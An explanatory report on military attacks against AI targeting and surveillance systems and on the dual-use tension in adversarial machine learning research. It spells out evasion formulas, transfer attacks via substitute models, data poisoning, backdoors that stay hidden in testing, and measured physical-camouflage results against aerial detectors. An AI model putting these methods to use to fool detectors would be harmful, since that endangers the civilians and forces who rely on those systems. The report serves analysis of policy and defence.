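# Military attacks on AI systems and their effect on open robustness research

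## What it means to attack an AI system, and why the research serves both sides

Counter-AI is military action meant to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI systems. It matters because armed forces now use AI to watch the battlefield and help choose targets. Many of the weaknesses it exploits come from how machine-learning models learn from data, and civilian models learn the same way. Researchers in universities and companies have studied these weaknesses openly for more than a decade, in a field called adversarial machine learning, which covers deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Between 2021 and July 2024, researchers posted more than 11,000 papers in this field to a single preprint server. Everyone whose model has such a weakness has a reason to want it made public, but a state may want to keep it secret so that it can use it as a weapon.

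### From the camera to the commander

The best documented military example is the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform built largely by the software company Palantir. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

When a drone films a truck on a road, its camera records each frame as a grid of numbers. An object detector, a model trained on labelled pictures to find and name things, takes each frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. In Maven, the truck then appears inside a yellow box on a user's screen, and an analyst checks the label. The software puts the detection on a map together with satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the US command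 for the Middle East was feeding the software from 179 data sources. Militaries call this whole system of sensors and analysis ISR, for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

The image then goes to a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends actions to commanders. The user selects the truck, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. A language model built on top of this system can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and answer analysts' questions in plain English.

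People check the label and order the strike, but they are much better at catching a deceived detector's false labels than the objects it misses. An analyst who looks into a yellow box can see that it holds a bus, but may never see a truck that didn't get a box, because the detector exists to spare people from watching all the video. One satellite company's technology chief told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure, and that these systems shape the decision before a human gets involved.

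An opponent can interfere with this chain at four places.

- **The training data**, long before the drone takes off. Maven itself began with a demonstration model that a startup trained on unclassified drone videos for $120,000, as Lawfare recounts. The scale has changed since: Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. Whoever can slip material into such a collection, or change its labels, can influence what the model learns.
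- **The live input.** Paint, a printed pattern, a decoy or a false signal changes what the sensor records, and the attacker never touches a computer.
- **The model itself**, which is a file of numbers called weights. A supplier or an intruder can alter it before delivery, and an enemy can recover a copy from a crashed drone.
- **The computers and links beneath it**: servers, radios, operating systems, cables.

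### The names of the attacks

The usual vocabulary for attacks on AI systems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft of a new edition (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), open for comment until 18 December 2026, keeps that scheme and concentrates on agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. NIST (2026) announced the draft with a separate index of attacks on agents. The 2025 definitions remain the settled ones until NIST adopts the draft.

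An *evasion attack* changes what a finished model sees so that it makes a mistake, often one that the attacker has chosen. The method follows from how training works. Training adjusts a model's weights so as to lower a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so as to raise the loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

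x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and ε limits how much any pixel can change. Another version looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model f output a chosen label t, by minimising ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t. The resulting image can look unaltered to a person even though the model gives it a different label.

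Nobody can edit the pixels inside an enemy's camera, so a military attack has to be physical and keep working as angle, distance and light change. Researchers have achieved this with black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and with printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. A drone is harder to fool. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) points out that surveillance systems usually track objects over time, and may add infrared, rather than only running a detector on isolated frames. Real attackers often use simpler methods than those in the literature. A man in New Jersey beat a face-recognition check by wearing wigs. Among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

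*Data poisoning* corrupts the data that a model trains on or looks up. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy across all inputs, so routine performance checks usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, which makes it far harder to catch.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In the original demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch and handled other images normally. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later input. This is hard to do in civilian life, but controlling the input is easier in war because an army can paint the trigger on its own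 trucks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse case, in which a tampered model behaves well in testing but directs fire at allied forces when it encounters a trigger.

*Model extraction* means reconstructing a model, or a working imitation of it, by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. Attackers mostly use it to prepare further attacks, which they can develop at their own pace once they have a good copy.

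How much the attacker knows matters as much as the method. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights and training data, while in a *black-box* attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and typically works from inputs and outputs. Bastian (2022) gave military examples of both in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a US Army Cyber Institute briefing. An enemy may gain white-box access by working out which open-source parts the developers used or by stealing the code. An enemy that captures a locked device and can feed it pictures has black-box access. Bastian added a third category, the "hidden box", in which the enemy can only guess the type of AI from the surveillance tactics it observes.

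The hidden box is probably the usual case in war. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but an army cannot show an enemy drone a thousand versions of a truck and read off the scores. An attack is still feasible because of *transferability*, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of it, and then uses the same attack on the target.

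Bastian reported a test of this on face matching. One neural network stood in for the deployed system, and a second, with a different architecture and trained on different pictures, served as the attacker's substitute. The testers used the one-step method above to make altered images on the substitute, then fed them to the deployed network. Across 100,000 image pairs, the attack substantially affected the deployed network's performance. The test somewhat favored the attacker, because the two networks were trained on separate parts of the same face collection, and an enemy's training data would differ more. Still, the result fits a wider finding that models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between categories.

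Transferability also means that flaws in military systems are seldom confined to them. A pattern that deceives a substitute built from public parts and then an enemy's detector may well deceive other detectors built from similar parts, including those used by friendly forces. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists driving, medical diagnosis, content moderation and factory inspection among the uses of vision models, and cites patches on traffic signs as a hazard for self-driving cars.

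### How this differs from jamming and bombing

A missile that hits a data centre disables the AI inside it, as does a jammer that cuts the link between a drone and an analyst. Neither attack exploits how the model learned, so both would work equally well against a system without AI. Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attacks on the "statistical, data-based nature" of AI systems as adversarial machine learning, and intrusions into the platforms that run them as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity.

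The distinction matters for disclosure because revealing an input that misleads a widely used type of image model might put a hospital that uses one at new risk, while revealing that a bomb destroys servers would not.

In the field, an attacker would combine these methods. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, makes that assumption in SABER, a programme to form a team that attacks American battlefield AI to test it. The team is to use physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques together. Its members will receive different amounts of information about the systems under test, so that the agency can compare levels of access. DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells them to account for several sensors at once, such as colour cameras alongside lidar or thermal imaging. When the programme started, researchers had shown poisoning, adversarial patches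 and model stealing under controlled conditions, but according to DARPA, nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risk to fielded systems remained largely unknown. Public evidence that these attacks work on models is therefore much stronger than public evidence that they work in battle.

### Why the research serves both sides

Dual-use research produces results that serve both protection and attack, or both civilian and military ends. Adversarial machine learning raises this problem in two ways.

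An army can use published attacks, for example to hide a vehicle from a detector, and this is a familiar worry about publishing them. But the people who judge defences need the same attacks, because testing a defence only against weak ones shows very little about how well it works. Researchers broke ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples in one paper and thirteen published defences in another. In the second, they used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Adversarial training, the most successful remedy, also relies on attacks. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels. Stronger attacks make the model more resilient, though it usually becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

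Attackers and defenders also share tools. In 2022 Bastian demonstrated evasion to a defence audience with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library that anyone, including an opposing army, can download. At the time, it held 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

Published defences get less attention than published attacks, but they raise a harder question. Robustness means how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed, by accident or on purpose. A method that improves it can protect a hospital's scanner or a car's camera, but it can also harden an enemy's targeting system against camouflage. Two papers that any government can read for free show how close civilian and military uses can be. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a way to train aerial object detectors to resist attack even when training images are scarce, as they usually are for military equipment.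 *AutoDetect* (2025), which is explicitly about military use, introduces a labelled set of military vehicle images, tests a poisoning attack on detectors trained with them, and presents a method for spotting such attacks.

Legal and political critics saw part of this early. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) used face recognition to argue that securing a system can harm people with good reason to resist it, such as those a government wants to track. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined the impact statements researchers attached to their papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that most treated more secure models as a benefit whatever the context. The paper acknowledges that these statements are limited evidence of what researchers really think. The assumption that more security is always good fits badly when a model selects targets, though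 it is easy to understand in a field whose standard examples are stop signs and spam.

Publishing a defence is still less dangerous than publishing an attack. Most users, such as hospitals, have no enemy whose models they want to fail, so they only gain from better defences. Better defences hurt those who have a reason to want a given kind of model to fail, such as a state that plans to attack it or people a government tracks with it.

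### Flaws that somebody has to report

Software security has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An intelligence service can use one to break into an opponent's machines, but the flaw keeps its value only while it stays secret. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

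Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, allows an agreed time for a repair, and then publishes. Public catalogues such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database collect the published flaws. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported that NIST wants to rebuild the database for a time when AI does much of the searching for flaws.

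This arrangement depends on people who look for flaws and report them. AI models need such people at least as much as other software does, because their defences mostly rest on experience and have no general proof of security. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical result, based on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of securing AI systems by continuous monitoring and updating. Continuous updating requires a steady supply of reported flaws. If states come to rely on these flaws as weapons, fewer people may look for them openly and report them.

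## How far attacking an opponent's AI has entered military doctrine

Doctrine is a military's approved account of how it fights. Units train and staffs plan according to it, so an idea in doctrine is much closer to use than one in a magazine article. Official doctrine and directives are therefore the strongest evidence that armed forces intend to attack AI. Budgets and requests for bids are weaker evidence, because they show that somebody will pay for a capability but not that it works. An exercise shows that a unit has tried something, usually in a form the organisers were happy to publicise. Articles by officers and analysts show only that people are discussing an idea.

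An army's choice of target also matters, because a state has a reason to keep a model's flaw secret only if its attack depends on that flaw.

### China's scheme

The fullest public scheme for attacking an enemy's AI comes from China. PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described it in May 2025 in a series on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war fought with AI. It divides the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a November 2025 analysis, the newspaper argued that the most reliable method is to attack all three at once.

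Counter-data operations change what the AI takes in. Troops can fit a vehicle with coatings and emitters so that its radar, heat and visual signals resemble those of another type of vehicle, and they can also imitate engine vibration. They can feed junk into the enemy's data or insert corrupted examples. NIST classifies the coating as an evasion attack and the corrupted examples as data poisoning, but the Chinese scheme groups them together because both reach the model through its data.

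Counter-algorithm operations use crafted inputs and logic tricks to interfere with how a model makes decisions. One aim is to break its "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. A reward is a score for how well a learning system has done. Many models stop receiving rewards when training ends, so this attack would require access to the training or a target that still uses rewards in the field.

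Attacks on computing power are the most traditional part of the scheme. "Hard-kill" attacks are physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links. "Soft-kill" attacks fill the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, which uses up the enemy's limited processing capacity and delays decisions. A 2024 study by PLA researchers used "soft-kill" more broadly, to also include polluted data, backdoors and adversarial attacks on models. Other PLA analysts urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre in ways that the enemy's models have not been trained to predict.

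A series in an official newspaper shows that the PLA wants its officers to think about attacking an adversary's AI, but it does not order any unit to do so. Defense One goes further than this evidence when it concludes that the PLA treats an adversary's AI as a set of targets and "assigns work to hit each part". China keeps its operational regulations secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain such a scheme.

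In a commentary on its military forum page, PLA Daily (2020) described algorithms built on big data as still fragile against "toxic data" and said that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. The writer worried that AI might prove unreliable and that great powers would adopt it anyway for fear of falling behind. By 2025, the newspaper was presenting the same fragility as something to exploit.

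Chinese writers still worry about their own side's AI. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. The proposed remedy was to add deception to simulations and war games, so that officers practise spotting bad advice and overriding it. Recent guidance also sets rules for how units collect, label and track data, and those rules are factored into performance scores. In Defense One's account, this guidance comes closest to an order, and it concerns protecting Chinese AI.

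### Zhurihe and the products on sale

The best-known Chinese example of deceiving AI in practice is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force, which plays the enemy, fired at night on the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue's guns began moving to avoid return fire, exercise control halted the action and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

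The Red commander said afterwards that he had scattered decoy guns across the range, and "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified both as real. Blue fired at them and revealed the positions of its own guns.

The explanation comes from the winning commander and does not separate the AI's mistakes from those of the sensors or the officers. Dummy guns also fooled artillerymen long before computers existed. The exercise is good evidence that the PLA practises deception against a force with AI-assisted targeting, but not that it can exploit a flaw in a model. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment trained the opposite skill by mixing real and fake targets so that its pilots had to tell them apart.

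Chinese companies sell equipment that fits the scheme. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures together. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false target signals. Much of this equipment would deceive a human observer as well as a model, and a catalogue listing is not evidence that the PLA has bought any of it.

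Some of the software is closer to adversarial machine learning. RealAI's RealSafe automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model and checks how well the model resists them. Tencent Cloud and Qi'anxin sell tools for testing and guarding AI models. The companies market these products as defence, but Defense One points out that using them also teaches skills for attacking an opponent's algorithms.

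### What the PLA asks companies to build

Requests for bids show what the PLA is trying to buy, regardless of what its newspaper prints. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's research centre CSET, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. This first study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and largely leaves robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites to later studies.

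The PLA mostly wants to see more and decide faster. It asked for software to combine satellite, radar, video and sonar data, find ships and submarines, track objects in orbit and support commanders' decisions. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems.

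Several requests deal with deception, mostly with defending against it. The PLA sought better recognition of camouflaged people, face recognition that resists spoofing, algorithms to counteract jamming, and a deepfake detector built from four different models. Its offensive requests included a library of algorithms for interfering with communications, AI tools to disrupt satellite signals, and systems to generate deepfakes, which deceive people. Probasco and colleagues describe no requests for ways to attack an opponent's AI model.

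This absence is only weak evidence. The collection contains no classified documents, and an army would naturally classify a plan to corrupt an enemy's model. Probasco and colleagues also did not count requests by technique or task, and they do not know which ones led to working systems. They omit references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. Still, the PLA uses public requests to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry, which have much of China's AI expertise. If attacks on models were already routine, one might expect the collection to contain some trace of them.

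Probasco and colleagues advise the United States to invest in deception, counter-sensing (preventing an enemy's sensors from collecting clear data) and resilience against Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They also want it to prepare to counter Chinese decision-support systems while talking to China about using such systems responsibly.

These aims could conflict. Some systems the PLA wants would use news, social media and business data to interpret world events for strategic decisions. The paper warns that the United States may need new ways to signal its intentions to a government that relies on such software. Washington would then want to deceive Chinese sensors about where its ships are while conveying its intentions accurately to the strategic software. If the sensors and the software share data, a false signal meant for the sensors could mislead the software too.

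### American tasks, prototypes and a draft law

Official American texts already treat an enemy's sensing and decision-making as something to disrupt, but they give little detail about how. In a leaflet on sensing, the U.S. Army (2025) predicted that the ability to sense, and to deny sensing to others, will determine who prevails in future. In a companion leaflet, the Army promised to improve its own sensing "while disrupting adversary sensing and decision-making", and to overcome enemy deception. Both are leaflets rather than field manuals, and the 2025 one carries a notice that its contents may change.

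In October 2026, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, issued a weightier text, a 46-page guide called *How The Army Fights*. *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026) summarised its method as disrupting the enemy's command and control, hitting its forces with firepower, finishing the job with ground troops, and continuing to function under attack. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations.

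Attacking an enemy headquarters that runs on decision-support software would count as disrupting command and control. A drone that imitates a larger force could deceive both an object detector and a human lookout. But disrupting command and control and deceiving the enemy are both older than AI, and a commander could do them with jammers and decoys without knowing anything about the enemy's models.

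One small Pentagon procurement is more explicit about targeting enemy AI. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a solicitation to small businesses for decoy phones that would mimic real people and fool enemy AI. The reasoning is probably that software looking for patterns in phone signals would soon notice a decoy that only transmits, so the decoy has to behave as if somebody owned it. The solicitation is still a request for research, and the phones would work by changing what the enemy's sensors pick up, without access to the model.

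The American text closest to a programme for exploiting flaws in enemy models is a proposed amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan (2026), a congressman from North Carolina, called for the Pentagon's chief AI officer to set up a cell to track military AI in China and other adversary states. The cell would keep a classified database of Chinese programmes, their key personnel and their suppliers. It would also "identify vulnerabilities in adversary artificial intelligence systems that could be exploited" to maintain the American military advantage.

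The same officer would run a classified research programme on countermeasures, in coordination with DARPA and the Pentagon's head of research. It would cover autonomous weapons, AI-directed cyber operations, AI-enhanced intelligence collection and AI-enabled command systems. Congress would learn of the priorities in a classified annex to a regular report.

The amendment has no provision for flaws that also exist in American or civilian models. Suppose the cell learned that a pattern defeats both a Chinese detector and a widely used civilian one. The amendment would direct the cell's staff to identify the flaw for exploitation, but not to warn the civilian users. Any duty to consider a warning would have to come from other rules.

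Harrigan's amendment is one member's proposal and binds nobody, but it suggests that in June 2026 the law did not yet explicitly assign these duties, although the Pentagon could have been doing similar work in secret.

Outside the military, Defense One also warns of a "deception gap", in which the United States and its partners could fall behind if they fail to master the new tools. The American programmes it describes as building blocks are all defensive. They include GARD, a DARPA programme on robustness, and TrojAI, which the intelligence agencies' research arm runs to detect backdoors. DARPA's SABER is also defensive in purpose.

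Defense One likewise recommends protecting the origin of data, monitoring models in the field, and equipping the units that play the enemy in exercises with AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits. It also recommends using both real and fake targets in every major exercise. People who learn to break American models this way would gain skills that work against foreign ones, but the recommendations don't cover when or how a commander should use those skills.

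### NATO's unanswered questions

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports the results of a study of how opponents might attack NATO's AI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it.

The project began with open documents and expert interviews. Policy experts and scholars then tested its assumptions in a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, using one case about autonomous weapons and another about decision support. The project ended with scenarios of how military AI might develop. Kunertova does not give the number of participants, and their rankings are based on expert opinion, not tests on real systems.

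Kunertova divides AI into the same three parts as the Chinese scheme, and takes the division from a 2020 paper by the American scholar Ben Buchanan. The experts expected four kinds of action against NATO's AI above all:

- blinding the sensors on ISR platforms
- spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms with data that fits no pattern
- damaging undersea cables
- spying in suppliers' laboratories

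Only the misinformation would exploit how a model handles its inputs, and attackers would not need to know of a particular flaw to use it. The experts judged people to be the most vulnerable part of the system, because of phishing, cognitive bias and the loss of skills. They ranked data and algorithms next, and computing power as the least vulnerable.

Kunertova concludes that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. The consequences can be worse, because a commander who depends on software to see and decide loses more when an enemy interferes with it. The comparison with existing cyber risks is convincing for stolen model weights, tampered software libraries and damaged data centres, since other digital systems face similar threats.

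This argument is less convincing for evasion attacks, which NIST distinguishes from ordinary intrusions. Someone who paints a truck to deceive a detector does not break into any computer, so the "disciplined cyber hygiene" that Kunertova recommends would not stop the attack. The disagreement matters because, if flaws in models were ordinary cyber flaws, governments could decide whether to disclose them through the procedures they already use for software.

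The workshop also considered how NATO should respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. Participants favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over NATO territory unacceptable. They cared more about the targets, physical damage and casualties than about whether the attacker had used AI. Electronic warfare, their preferred military response, can defeat a drone without exploiting anything its model has learned.

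Kunertova leaves open whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation, and urges the allies to agree on protocols for such cases. That suggests NATO has no settled counter-AI doctrine. Such a doctrine would also need to specify who acts, because NATO relies on its member states for certain types of cyber operation.

Kunertova advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity" to protect its own AI systems. NATO would show that it can withstand attacks but keep the internal design of sensitive AI hidden, so that adversaries could not work out what they would really lose by attacking. NATO would still need to tell an attack from a malfunction, and the secrecy should not weaken accountability inside the alliance.

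This policy would also keep independent researchers from examining the systems. Kunertova proposes that NATO test them through joint attack exercises and data-poisoning drills with industry, and create a trusted group of suppliers. This testing could find many flaws, but people outside the group might not hear about them, even if their own models had the same flaws. Secrecy also wouldn't fully protect the systems, because attacks developed on one model can work on another. It would help most if it hid which public components NATO had used, since an opponent could use the same components to build a good substitute model.

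### Russia, Taiwan and Australia

The Russian doctrine that Kunertova discusses concerns weapons and electronics, not AI models. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has also been developing a strike system that combines electronic warfare, uncrewed aircraft, hypersonic weapons and low-yield nuclear warheads. In Ukraine, GPS jamming and communications blackouts already affect the fighting. These methods can disable a drone whether AI guides it or a person flies it by radio.

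The clearest proposal from Taiwan to attack an opponent's AI is in an article in the navy's professional journal. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張, warns that Chinese decision systems can fill in gaps in what they observe and so defeat the concealment that Taiwan's navy uses to preserve its forces. It recommends that the navy develop ways to disrupt Chinese AI by polluting its data and using tactical deception. This is one writer's advice, and the navy has not announced it as policy.

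*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (Layton, 2021), part of a series of studies from the Australian Defence College, addresses operational concepts for future wars with AI. Military colleges publish such studies to develop ideas for professional debate, and troops do not have to follow them.

### Present practice or forecast

If counter-AI were standard doctrine, ordinary units would routinely train, equip and plan for it. China comes closest to this in deceiving AI-assisted sensors, which its forces already practise. China has also published a detailed scheme for attacking the models themselves, but there is no public sign that its units carry it out, so calling such attacks standard doctrine is still a prediction.

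Attacking an opponent's AI is still a forecast for the United States too, though the Army intends to disrupt enemy sensing and decision-making and the Pentagon is seeking early prototypes of decoys against enemy AI. NATO is further from doing this because its members have not yet agreed on how to classify an attack on data. Russia already uses electronic warfare, but it is not specific to AI. For Taiwan and Australia, the evidence consists of proposals and professional debate.

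Secret practice may be ahead of what has been published. An army can display its decoys openly, because they often keep working after the enemy learns about them. But it has good reason to hide a pattern that makes a particular detector fail, because the enemy could retrain the detector. The attacks that give states the strongest reason to keep flaws secret are therefore the least likely to appear in published doctrine, tenders or accounts of exercises.

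## Camouflage, decoys and false signals against AI-assisted surveillance

Evasion attacks can calculate a disguise that works against a particular kind of model. A disguise that works on digital images may still fail on a truck in a field, because the enemy can choose the angle from which a drone views it.

### Designing a pattern for every angle

The fast gradient sign method alters a single picture. A painted truck carries the same pattern in every picture anyone takes of it, so published methods search for the pattern that works best on average:

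p* = arg max (p ∈ P) E (t ∼ T) [ L( f( A(x, p, t) ), y ) ]

Here A(x, p, t) is the image a camera records when the pattern p is on the object in scene x, under viewing condition t, which is one combination of angle, distance and lighting. As before, f is the model, L is the loss and y is the truth, in this case that a truck is present. E is the average loss over a range of conditions T. The attacker searches the set of allowed patterns P for p*, the one with the highest average loss.

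The set P limits the search to realistic patterns. It can exclude patterns larger than the vehicle's roof, colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and details too fine for a distant camera to record. An attacker who also wants to deceive people can require the pattern to resemble grass or foliage. The software cannot compute the average over every possible view, so it samples some at random, changes the pattern in the direction that raises the loss across them, and repeats.

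A hypothetical example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose one pattern fools a detector every time from one of ten angles but never from the other nine, while a second pattern fools it 60% of the time from every angle. An attacker who tested only the angle where the first pattern works would choose that pattern, even though it succeeds just 10% of the time on average across all ten. Comparing the averages would lead the attacker to choose the second pattern instead.

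Distance and light cause similar problems. A pattern that covers a hundred pixels from nearby may cover only ten from high up, so its details blur together. Sunlight and shade change its colours. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents a method for wearable camouflage, explains that flat digital patterns do not transfer to the changing viewpoints of drone reconnaissance. Most attackers therefore test their attacks in simulation first, but according to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack can be only about as good as the simulator's imitation of real scenes.

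Even with better simulation, a high average can also hide a pattern's complete failure from one direction, and the enemy may happen to fly there.

Researchers now test camouflage from many more views than they once did. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests in a driving simulator from eight heights and at every second degree around the car, 1,440 directions in all. The researchers then printed the patterns on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. They designed the camouflage using knowledge of one detector and treated the others as unknown. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes tests with a full-size Audi and a system that combines several camera views into one three-dimensional picture. It counts a success only when the system detects a car in ordinary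 paint but misses it in camouflage. This is sensible because an attack would otherwise get credit for the detector's ordinary mistakes.

### A printed sheet on a car roof

The closest recent public test of hiding from a drone comes from *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a paper from Incheon National University in South Korea. Woo and Lee trained YOLOv3, a widely used but ageing detector, to find cars from above, then designed patterns against it with full knowledge of its weights. One pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. Another was a set of three 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car.

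They digitally pasted the patterns into aerial images and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score fell from 56 to 6 with the roof sheet and to 7 with the strips.

A random pattern on the roof also lowered the score, to 20, so simply covering the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, and the calculated pattern added 14. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the calculated patterns, and their other measure supports this better. The calculated roof sheet cut the detector's confidence by 73% on average, and the random one by 29%. The comparison still suggests that an army may get much of the effect from an ordinary tarpaulin.

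The researchers then printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed three cars from about 40 metres up at one site and from a drone at 60 metres at another. They compared the detector's average confidence with and without the patterns.

| Pattern and view | Confidence left, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| Roof sheet, 40 m, parked or moving | 20% to 34% |
| Ground strips, 40 m, parked in sun | 43% and 75% |
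| Roof sheet, 60 m, one test in shade | 21% |
| Roof sheet, 60 m, one test in sun | 75% |

The strips cut confidence the most in simulation, so an attacker relying on simulation would have chosen them. Outdoors, they did worse than the roof sheet, probably because the camera could see the roof more consistently.

The outdoor figures also give the detector's confidence as a percentage of its normal level, not the rate at which it detects cars. Suppose a detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.95 and reports anything above 0.5. If its confidence falls to 20% of normal, or 0.19, it no longer marks the car on the analyst's screen, but at 75% of normal, or 0.71, it still does.

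Woo and Lee also tried adding simulated rain, fog and snow while designing the patterns, and concluded that this did not help. The patterns designed with simulated weather reduced confidence less, but they lowered the precision score slightly more in all three arrangements tested. Two reasonable measures can therefore rank the same designs differently, which makes it hard to compare success rates between papers.

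### Camouflage that looks like the surroundings

A brightly coloured sheet on a truck may hide it from a detector but attract people's attention. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to deceive both detectors and people. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

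The method uses an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photograph. The generator first learns to copy the style of a reference area while keeping the vehicle's shape. A second stage rewards it for edits that make a known detector classify the vehicle as background. The reference can be the ground right beside the vehicle or something typical of the whole scene, such as grass. The second option is more practical because a moving truck cannot be repainted each time its surroundings change.

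On 728 aerial test images from New Zealand, one detector's average precision fell from 98 to 18 with the first kind of camouflage and to 28 with the second. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. Older methods did far less damage to the same detector, whose score stayed at 84 or above with faint noise and at 89 or above with small patches.

Fang and colleagues also tested the camouflage on detectors they had not used to design it. The scores below are averages across the two kinds of camouflage.

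| Detector under attack | Ordinary cars | Camouflage designed on Faster R-CNN | Camouflage designed on ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98 | 23 (known model) | 11 |
| ViTDet | 98 | 34 | 12 (known model) |
| YOLOv5 | 97 | 32 | 39 |
| YOLOv8 | 95 | 19 | 25 |

The camouflage transferred very well to detectors it was not designed for, and in one case it worked better than camouflage designed for the detector being tested. It also worked against general-purpose models that handle both images and text, whose accuracy at telling whether a picture contained a vehicle fell from 96% to about 11%.

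Ordinary camouflage probably explains part of this success. Each pixel in the aerial images covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, so a car is only about 36 pixels long. If software repaints those pixels to look like grass, any detector has little left to find, whatever its particular flaws. This would also explain why the effect carried over so well, and would mean that the attack depends less on a secret weakness that someone could disclose and fix.

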